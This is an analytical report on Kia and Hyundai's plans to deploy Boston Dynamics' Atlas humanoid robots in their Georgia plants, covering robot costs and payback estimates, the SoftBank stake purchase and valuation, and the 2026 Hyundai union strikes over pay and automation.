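Suppose Atlas has to fill a cart with steering wheels for the next ten cars. It needs up-to-date information on the order of those cars, which can change if the paint shop holds one back, and on which rack holds each wheel and whether that rack is empty. When the cart is full, something has to collect it while the robot keeps out of the way. If separate systems hold this information, engineers must connect the robot to each one, and a worker may have to pass on whatever is missing. With shared software, engineers can make the connection once and reuse it for every later robot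 and task.

The software could also help Kia reuse work done at the Metaplant. If both plants use the same descriptions of cars, parts and racks, a task Atlas has learned at one should need less adjustment at the other. The robot would still have to adjust to different lighting, floor space and containers.

Song was more optimistic in his May remarks. He reportedly said that a process that works with Atlas at one plant can work the same way at others because the group's "production systems and factory structures are the same". That is hard to reconcile with Kia's slides, which call for extra investment at West Point, or with the differences between the buildings.

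Song may still be largely right about sequencing. The robot works beside the racks, some distance from the line, and handling a steering wheel there is much the same whether the car travels on a conveyor or a sled. But in assembly the robot has to reach into the car, so differences in how the car moves, how high it sits and how much room there is around it could all force engineers to repeat their tests.

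The timing may be tight. Kia's chief financial officer, Seung Jun Kim, listed the software-defined factory and a system of production cells that would make the plants more flexible as "mid- to long-term" tasks. Kia gave no completion date for either. If the software at West Point is late, Kia could still bring in a few robots in 2029 with temporary connections, but adding more would be harder.

### Mistakes in the news coverage

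Only the Metaplant starts using Atlas in 2028, although The Next Web's article opens by saying that Kia would put the robots in its "Georgian factories from 2028". The article later gives the correct date for West Point. *Kia plans Won49tn capex on EVs, software and robotics by 2030* (Vimal, 2026) and *Kia Aims to Lead the Future Mobility Market* (Kim, 2026) both distinguish between the two plants.

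The mistake is easy to make because the Metaplant provides much of Kia's US capacity. According to Lee Sang-su's summary, Kia counts on 240,000 cars a year there and 350,000 at West Point. The 240,000 is about two-fifths of the 580,000 cars a year that the Metaplant's managers want to reach in 2028. Atlas may therefore be sorting parts for Kia cars a year or more before it enters a Kia factory.

A second error is Claims Journal's report that Kia "will invest more than $500 million" in physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines in the real world, and in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The slides list "$500M+ invested in AI infrastructure and talent" under Boston Dynamics' strategic advantages. They don't name Kia as the source of the money, and the past tense suggests that Boston Dynamics has already spent at least part of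 it.

The documents do not support the claim that Kia itself will invest $500 million. Kia's release probably caused the confusion by presenting the sum as part of a strategy that "Kia and Boston Dynamics are pursuing", without specifying who will pay or over what period. Kia may well bear some of the cost indirectly, since it owns part of a company that has needed its shareholders' support.

The release also lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and the chipmaker Nvidia among the sources of AI skill. When an investor asked what the work with Google DeepMind had produced, the speakers replied that it was only three months old. The partners had spent that time dividing up their roles and discussing the system's initial design.

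### Atlas in Kia's wider plans

Kia plans to invest 49 trillion won (about $33 billion, according to Vimal) between 2026 and 2030. Kim reports that this is the largest five-year plan in the company's history, 7 trillion won more than the previous one. Kia has allocated 21 trillion won, or 43%, to what it calls future businesses, up from 19 trillion.

The 21 trillion won covers electrification, autonomous driving and robotics together, and one of the slides adds software-defined cars and smart factories. Kia did not publish robotics' share. New electric models and batteries are expensive to develop, so they could easily take most of the money. Even if Kia were paying the whole $500 million for AI, that would be only about 3.5% of the total.

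The rest of the strategy shows that Kia is under pressure. It cuts the 2030 sales target from the 4.19 million vehicles set a year earlier (Kia, 2025) to 4.13 million, and the target for electric vehicles from 1.26 million to 1 million. Kia now relies more on hybrids and wants to double its US hybrid range from four models to eight. More versions of each car mean more parts to sort, which could add to the sequencing work at West Point, although Kia did not give this as a reason for bringing in Atlas.

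Kia's operating profit was 8.0% of revenue in 2025 and would have been 10.7% without US tariffs, according to the slides. On revenue of 114 trillion won, the difference is about 3 trillion won. Kia expects tariffs, exchange rates and higher sales incentives together to reduce its profit by another 2.4 trillion won in 2026, but hopes to more than offset this with higher sales, higher prices and lower costs.

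This gives Kia good reason to build more cars in America. It wants to sell 1.02 million vehicles a year there by 2030, for a market share of 6.2%. Its US capacity of 590,000 would cover 58% of that, and Kia told investors that Mexico could supply up to 200,000 more. About 230,000 would still have to come from further away, and each additional car built at Kia's Georgia plants would reduce that number.

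The sales goal also gives Kia a reason to be careful with Atlas. West Point accounts for about three-fifths of the company's US capacity. If robots there deliver the wrong parts and stop the line, Kia loses cars it cannot easily replace without paying tariffs. Using Atlas at the Metaplant first shifts some of that risk to a plant Kia shares with Hyundai.

Atlas seems to play little part in Kia's profit forecasts. Kia is aiming for a 10% operating margin in 2030, a target that Kim, the chief financial officer, based on new models, cheaper hybrid and battery systems, local supply and smart factories. His list of measures includes cutting the cost of the next hybrid system by 15%, but no savings from humanoid robots. Kia's closing message mentions robotics as a way to make manufacturing more innovative. Giving Atlas a small role in the forecasts is sensible, because the robot won't reach Kia's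 own plant until late 2029, too late to do much for the 2030 results.

Kim and Park (2026) wrote in *2026년 CID 리뷰*, a note from the brokerage Daishin Securities, that investors mainly wanted to know what role Kia would play in the group's work on robots and self-driving cars. On robots, Kia said it would help make them as well as use them, and that the group would build robots for its American and Korean plants in those countries. Kia did not say which parts it would make or how much it would invest in production.

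### Robots for delivery vans

Kia's release also describes a parcel delivery plan that does not involve Atlas. It combines Kia's electric vans, which the company calls PBVs ("Platform Beyond Vehicle"), with Boston Dynamics' other two robots, Stretch and Spot. Stretch loads the van, and Spot carries heavy items to the customer. The slides also include a robot arm inside the van that moves the cargo around so that the right parcel is ready at each stop.

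Kia has two new vans in mind for this, the PV7, due in 2027, and the PV9, due in 2029. Its van business is still small. Kia sold about 8,500 of its first model, the PV5, in 2025 and wants to sell 54,000 in 2026. It aims to sell 232,000 vans across all models in 2030, down from the target of 250,000 it announced a year earlier. A delivery system that other van makers cannot offer might help it reach that target.

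To show the size of the opportunity, the slides include a forecast that the world market for last-mile delivery will be worth $288 billion in 2030, but most of that market has nothing to do with robots. The slides also forecast a shortage of 160,000 drivers in the United States, but none of the three machines drives the van. As long as a driver has to be on board, Spot and the robot arm must save enough of the driver's time, or prevent enough injuries, to pay for themselves. Stretch is easier to justify because it already unloads trucks in warehouses and a single robot could load many vans a day.

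Boston Dynamics' roadmap puts delivery last among Spot's uses, after equipment inspection and security patrols. Kia did not give a date for a delivery trial or name a company that had agreed to one.

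## Robot numbers, costs and ownership, May to July 2026

Less than six weeks after Kia's investor day, Hyundai Motor Group presented its robot business to investors again, this time in Boston. JPMorgan Chase hosted the session on 18 May 2026, and six group companies attended, including Kia, Hyundai Mobis and Boston Dynamics, according to The Investor, a Korean business news site. The group said it would put more than 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia factories before selling to outside customers. It also announced an American actuator factory, which Hyundai Mobis will run from 2028.

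### What the group presented in Boston

Kia's April slides had already included the figure of 25,000 robots. The slides from Boston, by Hyundai Motor Group (2026), label it "captive demand", meaning demand from buyers in the seller's own group, and show it alongside sequencing and assembly work. Kim Heung-soo, an executive vice president, presented the plan. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*, the group wants to secure its first buyers internally so that Boston Dynamics does not have to enter an uncertain market without orders.

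In January, Boston Dynamics promised to take on other customers from early 2027, so the group probably doesn't mean that outsiders must wait until it has all 25,000 robots.

Amanda McMaster, the interim chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said robots would be used first in industry, then in services such as offices and shops, and eventually in homes. Factories come first because their surroundings and tasks repeat and the return on a robot is easier to calculate.

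On the same day, at separate investor meetings abroad, Kia's chief executive, Ho Sung Song, repeated the dates of 2028 for the Metaplant and 2029 for West Point. The Korean Car Blog's *Kia to Deploy Boston Dynamics’ Humanoid Robot 'Atlas' to U.S. Plants* (2026) quotes Song saying the group would use the robots "in large numbers" at the US plants for one to two years to gather data and ensure safety. Other factories would presumably follow in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

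Most of the 25,000 robots will have to go to those other factories. The total is about three times the 8,100 jobs Hyundai has promised at the Metaplant campus by 2031, and West Point could not plausibly use the rest.

The group has given two dates for large-scale production. The Boston slides show a robot factory opening in 2028 with an "initial capacity" of 30,000 a year. A month earlier, the group's chairman, Chung Euisun, said it aimed to produce up to 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung*. Both could be right if the factory opens in 2028 and takes two years to reach full output. In that case, Kia would receive its first robots for West Point while production was still increasing and each robot was still expensive.

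### Comparing 25,000 robots with 30,000 a year

The Investor calculated that the 25,000 robots would take up about 83% of the 30,000 that Hyundai wants to make each year. This comparison is misleading because 25,000 is a total for several years, while 30,000 is what the factory could build in one. IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese report from October, distinguishes the two figures and says the 25,000 covers "the next few years".

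If the group spreads its purchases evenly over five years, it will buy 5,000 robots a year, or 17% of the factory's capacity. Over ten years, the share falls to 8%. The factory is therefore much further from being sold out than the 83% figure suggests. On the five-year schedule, it would need other buyers for five out of every six robots, or would have to run well below capacity.

### The actuator factory

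Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that Hyundai Mobis would supply the actuators for Atlas, and the Boston slides show a planned factory making more than 350,000 actuators a year from 2028. The slides list this factory and the one that will assemble the robots as separate projects, although the Asia Business Daily treated them as one.

Making 350,000 actuators a year would provide 11.7 for each of 30,000 robots. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, so the actuator factory could not supply every joint at that rate of robot production. The table shows how many robots it could equip under different assumptions. The middle row assumes six joints in each leg and seven in each arm, a common layout for a humanoid.

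| Actuators per robot from Hyundai Mobis | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| 11.7 | 30,000 |
| 26 (arms and legs only, illustrative) | About 13,500 |
| 56 (one for every degree of freedom) | 6,250 |

The slides do not identify which joints the actuators will drive. Hyundai Mobis might make only the large actuators for joints such as the hips, knees and shoulders, while other suppliers provide the small motors in the hands. It might also expand the factory later, or the robot factory might make far fewer than 30,000 robots a year at first.

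The Investor cites industry officials who expect more than ten actuators per robot, and The Asia Business Daily gives about ten. These figures may not be independent evidence, since they may simply come from dividing the capacity for 350,000 actuators by the capacity for 30,000 robots, which gives about 11.7.

On 30 October, Hyundai Mobis said it would build prototype actuators for Atlas in November (권, *현대모비스, 3분기 영업익 9141억원·17.2%↑…“11월 아틀라스 액추에이터 시제품 생산*, 2026). It also planned to double the number of staff working on them (이데일리, *현대모비스, 3분기 영업익 17% 증가…내달 아틀라스 액추에이터 생산*, 2026). That leaves between one and two years to test the design and start mass production. The Atlas robots built before then presumably use actuators from elsewhere, so running them for thousands of hours would reveal little about how long the Mobis parts last.

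### How far the cost could fall

The Investor cites industry estimates that an Atlas would cost $130,000 to $140,000 to produce early in mass production, and around $30,000 once Boston Dynamics had built more than 50,000. The Asia Business Daily reports $140,000 and $30,000 without naming a source. The companies have not published these figures.

Production costs often follow a learning curve, in which each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage. The formula is

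C(n) = C(m) × (n/m)^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth robot, C(m) is the known cost of an earlier one, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of the number of robots built cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). If robot number 1,000 costs $135,000 and number 50,000 costs $30,000, then b is about 0.38 and each doubling has to cut the cost by 23%.

The estimates do not define "early" mass production, and the result depends heavily on the definition. A factory building 30,000 robots a year would finish its first 1,000 within two weeks and its first 10,000 in four months, and either point could count as early.

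| Robot that costs $135,000 | Cut per doubling needed to reach $30,000 at number 50,000 | Cost of number 50,000 if each doubling cuts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Number 100 | 15% | $18,000 |
| Number 1,000 | 23% | $38,000 |
| Number 10,000 | 48% | $80,000 |

A cut of about 20% per doubling is a reasonable comparison. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright described a fall of roughly that size in the labour needed to build each aircraft, and solar panel prices have fallen at a similar rate over several decades. At that rate, $30,000 is somewhat optimistic if the high cost applies to the 1,000th robot, and very unlikely if it applies to the 10,000th.

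Neither product is a close match for a humanoid robot. Solar panels have no moving parts, and their learning rate is based on the whole industry's output. Atlas also contains parts that other industries already make in huge numbers, such as battery cells and cameras, and building another 50,000 robots will barely change what those parts cost. But moving from building robots by hand to making them in a purpose-built factory can cut costs in a single step, which a smooth curve does not capture.

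Hyundai Mobis could help most with actuators, which The Investor reports make up about 60% of a humanoid's material costs. If the same share applies to the full $135,000, actuators account for $81,000 and everything else for $54,000. Atlas would then cost more than $30,000 even if the actuators were free, so the computers, sensors, structure, batteries and final assembly would also have to become much cheaper.

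The group's own demand, 25,000 robots, is also only half the 50,000 in the estimate. The 25,000th robot would cost about $39,000 on the 23% curve and about $57,000 on the 48% curve. To reach $30,000, Boston Dynamics would have to sell another 25,000 robots, either to outside customers or as replacements for worn-out ones.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Kia will compare the cost of Atlas with the cost of the work it takes over. The payback time is the number of years until the savings cover the initial outlay:

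payback time = (purchase + integration) ÷ (yearly labour cost saved − yearly upkeep)

Integration means connecting the robot to the factory's systems, preparing the workstation and teaching the task. Kia has not published any of these values for Atlas, so the example below relies on assumptions.

| Item | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $135,000 | Middle of the industry estimate for early production, with no profit for the seller |
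| Integration | $65,000 | Round figure, about half the purchase cost |
| Upkeep | $20,000 a year | Round figure for repairs, software and power, the same for any number of shifts |
| One worker on one shift | $80,000 a year | Round figure for pay, benefits and payroll taxes, about $38 an hour, not Kia's actual cost |
| Labour saved | Robot's speed × number of shifts × $80,000 | Assumes that the robot needs no help and that the plant saves the full cost of the work |

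A robot that works one shift at half human speed does $40,000 worth of work a year. Upkeep takes $20,000 of that, so recovering the $200,000 outlay takes ten years. The robot saves more if it works more shifts.

| Shifts a day | Half of human speed | A quarter of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 years | Never |
| Two | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Three | 2 years | 5 years |

The number of shifts matters as much as speed in this example. If the Metaplant does not get the third shift that its managers want by 2028, the faster robot will take more than three years to pay for itself instead of two. Slow robots also need more space, because two of them have to work side by side to match one person.

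Failures lengthen the payback time further. Suppose a robot makes 200 picks a shift, half as many as a person. If 10% of those picks fail and a worker spends two minutes on each failure, the robot takes up 40 minutes of the worker's shift. With three shifts a day, that costs $20,000 a year and raises the payback time from two years to two and a half.

Higher wages shorten a robot's payback time. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, a robot working at half speed on three shifts pays for itself in about a year and a half. If Atlas cost only $30,000 and nothing else changed, the payback time for a worker who costs $80,000 a year would be just under a year. A quarter-speed robot on one shift would never pay off, even if Kia got it free, because upkeep would cost at least as much as the robot saved.

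Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* reports that each robot costs $130,000 and that Hyundai believes Atlas will earn this back within two years. In the example above, that requires the robot to work at half of human speed for three shifts without failures. The Boston slides also mention an average payback of two years, but they list it beside figures for Boston Dynamics' existing business, which has more than 500 customers in over 40 countries. Atlas had not yet worked for a paying customer in regular production, so the average must come from the company's other robots, mainly Spot.

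Spot's results may not carry over to Atlas. A robot that inspects equipment can pay for itself by preventing one expensive breakdown, while a sequencing robot has to recover its cost gradually, through each part it picks. According to the slides, Spot also works for 3,000 hours between human interventions, or 375 eight-hour shifts. Walking a route and taking readings is much easier than handling parts, but the figure gives some idea of how reliable a robot has to be before hundreds of companies will buy it.

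The price Kia pays will also differ from the production cost, because Boston Dynamics will eventually want a profit. IBK Securities, a Korean brokerage, expects the company to sell 65,000 robots of all three models in 2030 for 10.9 trillion won, according to 송 (2026), in *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저*. That is about 167 million won ($124,000) in revenue per robot, some of which may come from software and services. If Atlas sells for a similar amount, falling production costs will benefit Boston Dynamics' shareholders more than the factories that use the robot.

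### Hyundai's statement of 16 July

Hyundai Motor Group restated its plans two months later, when it announced that it was buying SoftBank's remaining stake of almost a tenth of Boston Dynamics. The group "currently plans" to deploy Atlas at the Metaplant from 2028, beginning with sequencing (Hyundai Motor Group, 2026). Using Atlas for assembly by 2030 is "subject to continued technology validation, operational readiness and business requirements".

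The last of those conditions, "business requirements", goes beyond the January plan, in which Atlas had to be proven at each job. It would let Hyundai postpone assembly work by Atlas even if the robot worked, for instance because it cost too much or car sales fell. The statement does not mention West Point, the 25,000 robots or the 30,000 a year, but it was mainly about the share purchase, so the omission doesn't show that Hyundai had dropped them.

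The group cited two demonstrations as signs of progress, in which Atlas carried a 23-kilogram refrigerator and delivered the ball at a World Cup match. The refrigerator demonstration is more relevant because the robot had to balance and move its whole body while holding something heavy and awkward. But neither demonstration shows how fast Atlas can sort car parts or how often it fails.

The summary of Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Motor Company Charts Profit-Driven Growth Roadmap at 2026 CEO Investor Day* (2026) makes a bolder claim, describing robotics as heading "toward full deployment by 2028". Hyundai labels the summary as AI-generated, and the July statement is the better guide.

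### The purchase of SoftBank's shares

When SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics in 2021, it kept a minority stake and a put option, the right to make the buyers purchase its remaining shares if Boston Dynamics did not list on a stock exchange within a set period. Hyundai received a call option, the right to buy those shares. In June 2026 SoftBank chose to sell. Reuters' *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics for $325 million* cites a Korean newspaper for the price and the size of the stake, 9.65%.

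Hyundai did not disclose the terms. Most reports give about 500 billion won, and the dollar figure varies with the exchange rate. Carscoops wrote 500 *million* won, which is too low by a factor of 1,000.

Kia owns its stake in Boston Dynamics through HMG Global, an investment company it shares with Hyundai Motor and Hyundai Mobis. Its indirect stake before the deal was 17.2%, according to 헤럴드경제, a Korean business newspaper. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* that the existing owners were considering dividing SoftBank's shares in proportion to their existing stakes. Kia would then own about 19%.

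| Owner | Before | After a proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| HMG Global | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| of which Kia | 17.2% | About 19% |
| Chung Euisun | 22.6% | 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 9.65% | 0% |

At the reported price, Kia's indirect share of the cost would be around 95 billion won (about $64 million at July's exchange rate), which is small next to its 49 trillion won investment plan. Boston Dynamics' running losses matter more. The company lost 528 billion won in 2025, and Kia's 17.2% share of that is 91 billion won, nearly as much as the one-off purchase.

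Boston Dynamics' shareholders have had to keep putting money in. Chung's total investment will reach about 800 billion won with his purchase of SoftBank's shares, according to *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯* (설, 2026). Subtracting the 120 billion won for that purchase and the 239 billion won he invested in 2021 leaves about 440 billion won for new shares that Boston Dynamics issued in between. If the group companies contributed in proportion, the owners together put in about 1.8 trillion won, close to the 1.76 trillion won that Boston Dynamics lost from 2021 to 2025.

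Hyundai did not yet own all of Boston Dynamics when headlines said it did. The July statement said shareholders were "pursuing" the purchase and still had to approve it, and in mid-September Reuters was still calling full ownership a plan. Even after the deal, Chung personally, rather than any company in the group, would own a quarter of Boston Dynamics.

### What Boston Dynamics is worth

SoftBank's sale valued Boston Dynamics at about 5 trillion won, according to Kiwoom Securities analyst Shin Yoonchul, quoted in Business Reporter. Other estimates are many times higher.

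| Basis | Value in trillion won |
|---|---|
| Hyundai's purchase, 2021 | About 1.2 |
| SoftBank's sale, 2026 | About 5 |
| Market estimate, July 2026 | About 30 |
| Market estimates cited by Samsung Securities, September 2026 | 50 to 100 |
| KB Securities, for 2035 | 128 |
| IBK Securities, for 2030 | 141 |

The low price is partly due to when its terms were set. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that people in the market attribute it to terms agreed in 2021, long before the new Atlas existed. The two sides did not negotiate a new price based on the company's value in 2026.

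SoftBank sold a few weeks before Hyundai's call option was due to open on 21 July at a higher price, according to Shin. If SoftBank had been confident that Boston Dynamics was worth 30 trillion won, it could have expected Hyundai to use that option and made more money by waiting. It instead took a lower but certain price, perhaps because it needed cash or doubted that Hyundai would pay more. Shin read the muted reaction of Hyundai's shares as a sign that investors were also questioning the valuations they had previously given the company.

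The highest forecasts depend on almost everything going well. IBK's forecast of 65,000 robots in 2030 is more than double the planned factory's initial capacity, so Boston Dynamics would have to expand the factory within two years of its opening or build robots elsewhere.

### A possible stock market listing

A listing would let Boston Dynamics raise money from new investors and let its current owners sell shares. 이데일리's *보스턴다이나믹스 완전 자회사화…정의선 두 가지 셈법* (2026) linked the SoftBank purchase to a future listing and to Chung taking full control of the group from the previous generation of his family. A listing would make it easier for Chung to sell his large personal stake.

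The group has never published a date for a listing. In May, Song told investors that Kia's side had not decided on the timing or whether to raise outside money. In July, Lee reported that the market expected a listing around 2028, when Atlas should be entering factories. At the time, analysts hoped the group would choose banks before the end of 2026 to manage the sale.

In September a senior executive at the parent company, who asked not to be named, said a 2027 listing "won't be easy", according to *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Boston Dynamics was still losing money and had not yet deployed Atlas at scale. The next day a Hyundai official told 송 that the group had not set a date for the listing, so it had not postponed it.

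Kim Joon-sung, an analyst at Meritz Securities, thinks 2029 or 2030 more likely, because Hyundai first has to collect operating data and improve the robots before it can sell them widely. If so, investors would be judging Boston Dynamics just as Kia was starting to use Atlas at West Point. That would give the group a reason to keep to its dates, but also to announce a deployment before it was substantial.

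Agility Robotics, another maker of humanoid robots, has already gone public. It merged with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money to buy a private business, and began trading on the Nasdaq in early November (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*). Investors will be able to use Agility's share price as a comparison when valuing Boston Dynamics, though Agility has no carmaker as its parent to fund it or buy its robots.

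### How much captive demand proves

Hyundai's case for buying its own robots is that somebody has to buy the expensive early ones. An outside customer has little reason to pay $135,000 for a machine that may be slow and need frequent help. Hyundai and Kia can accept a poor return on the first few thousand robots because, as owners of Boston Dynamics, they benefit when later ones become cheaper and better.

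This is a sound argument for developing Atlas this way, but purchases made for that reason are weak evidence that the robot is worth its price.

The price is a particular concern for Kia's other shareholders. If Kia pays $10,000 too much for each robot, it gets the equivalent of $1,900 back through its 19% stake in Boston Dynamics, and the remaining $8,100 goes to the company's other owners, including $2,500 to Chung. The group has not published a price or explained how it will set one, though nothing in the published plans suggests that it intends to overcharge Kia.

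Some investors also doubt the schedule. Kim Hyun-su, a fund manager at IBK Asset Management, told Reuters that it might take "far more time" for humanoids to replace people on the assembly line. His view contrasts with the forecast of 141 trillion won from IBK Securities, which shares the IBK brand.

A buyer with no stake in Boston Dynamics would provide better evidence, and a possible one appeared in November. *현대차 보스턴다이나믹스, 반도체 공장에 '아틀라스' 투입…내년 현장 테스트* (이, 2026) reported that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, had agreed to help test whether Atlas could work in semiconductor production, with field tests in 2027. The Boston slides list GlobalFoundries as an existing customer in the chip industry. It has agreed only to a test, but unlike Kia, it can reject the robot if it is too slow or too expensive.

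## How workers and unions responded in Korea and Georgia

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea wants the power to turn Atlas down, as GlobalFoundries can. On 22 January 2026, less than three weeks after the launch in Las Vegas, the union told its members in an internal letter that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without its agreement with management. Reuters reported on the letter in *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), carried by DZRH News. The dispute became part of that summer's wage conflict, in which Hyundai's workers went on strike for a total of 60 hours.

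The union has just under 40,000 members, all in Korea. Kia's Korean workers negotiate separately, and neither group bargains for anyone at the two Georgia plants, where Atlas is due to start.

### The union's objections in January

The union expected robots to cause "a huge employment shock", according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). Its main argument was that robots would cost less than workers. In a statement quoted by The Asia Business Daily (2026), the union said that three workers earning 100 million won each cost a company 300 million won a year, whereas a robot needs only maintenance after purchase. The Korea Times put that maintenance at up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year, and The Asia Business Daily put the purchase price at about 200 million won.

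On those figures, a robot that replaced three people would pay for itself in under nine months. But Hyundai's Korean lines run two shifts, so a robot at one workstation could replace two people at most, and only if it worked as fast as they do. The union's example is closer to what Hyundai might hope for eventually than to what the first robots will achieve.

The union also objected to the growth of the Metaplant. It pointed out that the factory's capacity would rise from under 100,000 cars a year to more than 500,000 by 2028, and accused Hyundai of planning to move Korean production abroad. US tariffs give Hyundai a reason to do this with or without robots. Workers in Ulsan, where Hyundai has its largest Korean factory, could therefore lose work both to robots and to the Georgia plant, which may build cars that Ulsan would otherwise export.

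### Which demands were about robots

Hyundai Motor's annual wage talks opened on 6 May. They usually deal with pay and retirement, but in 2026 the union also demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Specifically, the union wanted Hyundai to consult it before introducing AI or robots, and to protect jobs and working conditions afterwards, according to a Korean report from early August, 설 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령*.

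Consultation is less than the union had insisted on in January, when it wanted the plan to require its agreement. That would have let the union block the plan, while a company that only has to consult can go ahead after explaining its plan and listening to objections. CBT News also says the union demanded consultation in the talks, so reports that it was striking for a veto fit the January letter better than the later demand.

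The demand for a fixed monthly salary was also linked to robots. Hyundai pays its factory workers by the hour, and they earn more by working overtime, nights and weekends. If automation reduces those extra hours, workers can lose income without losing their jobs. On 8 July, five days before the first strike, the two sides agreed to commission a joint study of a fixed salary.

The union's other main demands were similar to those Korean carmakers face most years, as Stan (2026) points out in *Hyundai robot strike*. It wanted 149,600 won (about $100) more in monthly base pay, a higher regular bonus and retirement at 65 instead of 60. It also asked for a performance bonus equal to 30% of Hyundai's 2025 net profit, which Lee estimates would cost more than 3 trillion won, or roughly 75 million won for each union member.

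### The strike vote and the summer strikes

On 24 June, 34,371 of the union's 39,668 members, or 86.65%, voted to authorise a strike (양, 2026, *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*). Stan wrote that 92% of the members had backed a strike, but 92% is the share of the 37,348 members who voted. A state committee suspended mediation on 25 June, which gave the union the legal right to strike.

The strikes began on 13 July and grew longer over the summer.

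| Dates | Strike on each shift | Total hours so far |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | 2 hours a day | 6 |
| 20–22 July | 4 hours a day | 18 |
| 29–31 July | 4 hours a day | 30 |
| August, before the 21st | Further partial strikes | 52 |
| 21 August | Full 8-hour shift | 60 |

The strike on 21 August was the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Each worker struck for 60 hours in total, and the production lines lost about 120 hours because both shifts took part.

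Industry estimates put lost production at around 55,200 cars, or 460 for each hour the lines were stopped. Most reports value the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, and *현대차 임단협 최종 타결···성과급 400%+1270만원* (황, 2026) gives 2.35 trillion. However, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives only "more than 1 trillion won".

The higher figure fits the number of cars much better, at about 42 million won ($30,000) a car. That is a plausible average for a company that also makes the luxury Genesis models, whereas 1 trillion won would mean only 18 million won a car. If sales losses built up evenly over the 60 hours, they would have passed 1 trillion won after about 26 hours, at the end of July. Lee's figure may be an older estimate that was still being quoted when the strikes ended.

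The 2.3 trillion won figure is an estimate of lost sales. The lost profit would be much smaller, because Hyundai saved the cost of parts for the cars it did not build and could make up some of the production later in the year.

### How far robots caused the strikes

Some reports treated Atlas as the main cause of the strike. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) attributes the strike to the union's opposition to the robot, and dates its start to 15 July, two days after it began.

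Hyundai said that the possible use of robots in its Korean factories was not part of the negotiations at all, according to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report based on an Ars Technica article. That is hard to accept, because the union had made a formal demand about AI and the August settlement included a passage on robotics. Hyundai also had a reason to play down the issue, since enthusiasm for its robots had helped push its shares to record highs in January.

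Pay and retirement were probably enough to cause a strike on their own. The union struck for 16 hours in 2025, months before Hyundai announced its plan for Atlas. In July 2026, Hyundai was offering to raise base pay by 89,000 won, about three-fifths of what the union wanted. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) and other reports on the end of the dispute list pay, bonuses, retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the points of conflict, but not robots.

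Robots might still explain why the strikes lasted almost four times as long as in 2025. In an August article, Lee calls new technology one of the key issues that delayed a deal. But an unnamed industry expert quoted by 설 attributed the longer strikes to a large bonus settlement that Samsung Electronics' union had recently won, which encouraged Hyundai's workers to believe that holding out would work.

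The way the strikes ended also suggests that robots were a secondary cause. The union went back to work with more money and some new hiring, but without the right to block Atlas or a guarantee that nobody would lose a job to it. Robots made workers more worried about their future and gave the union another reason to strike, but there is little evidence that its members would have given up 60 hours of pay over Atlas alone.

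### What the settlement says about robots

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative deal early on 25 August, after 111 days of talks. The table compares the deal's terms with the union's demands and is based mainly on 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 60시간 파업 끝 잠정합의…기본급 10만원·성과금 400%* (2026).

| Issue | Union's demand | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Performance bonus | 30% of 2025 net profit | 400% of monthly pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
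| Regular bonus | Increase to 800% | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
| Retirement age | 65 instead of 60 | 65 if the law changes |
| Staffing | More workers | 500 new production workers in 2027 and 2028 |
| AI and robots | Consultation in advance, guaranteed jobs and conditions | Information and a joint response |

On new technology, the settlement commits Hyundai and the union to "transparently share information" about new projects and how the company carries them out. They would also "jointly respond to future changes in the industry", according to the company statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

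This requires Hyundai to inform the union. "Jointly respond" suggests some consultation too, but the published wording does not specify when Hyundai has to consult the union or what happens if they disagree, and it does not require the union's consent. The union also accepted that physical AI and robotics were essential to Hyundai's competitiveness and survival, a major change from its position in January.

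The hiring promise is more concrete, with 200 workers due in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) presents the settlement as a trade in which the company gets automation and the union gets jobs. It also reports that more than 2,000 production workers retire each year. The 500 recruits would replace at most one in eight of the workers retiring over two years.

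If Hyundai hires nobody else, the workforce could shrink by 3,500 in those two years without any dismissals. Robots can take over the jobs of workers who retire, which makes it easier to bring them in without a confrontation. The number of jobs can therefore fall even if the company keeps a promise to protect current workers.

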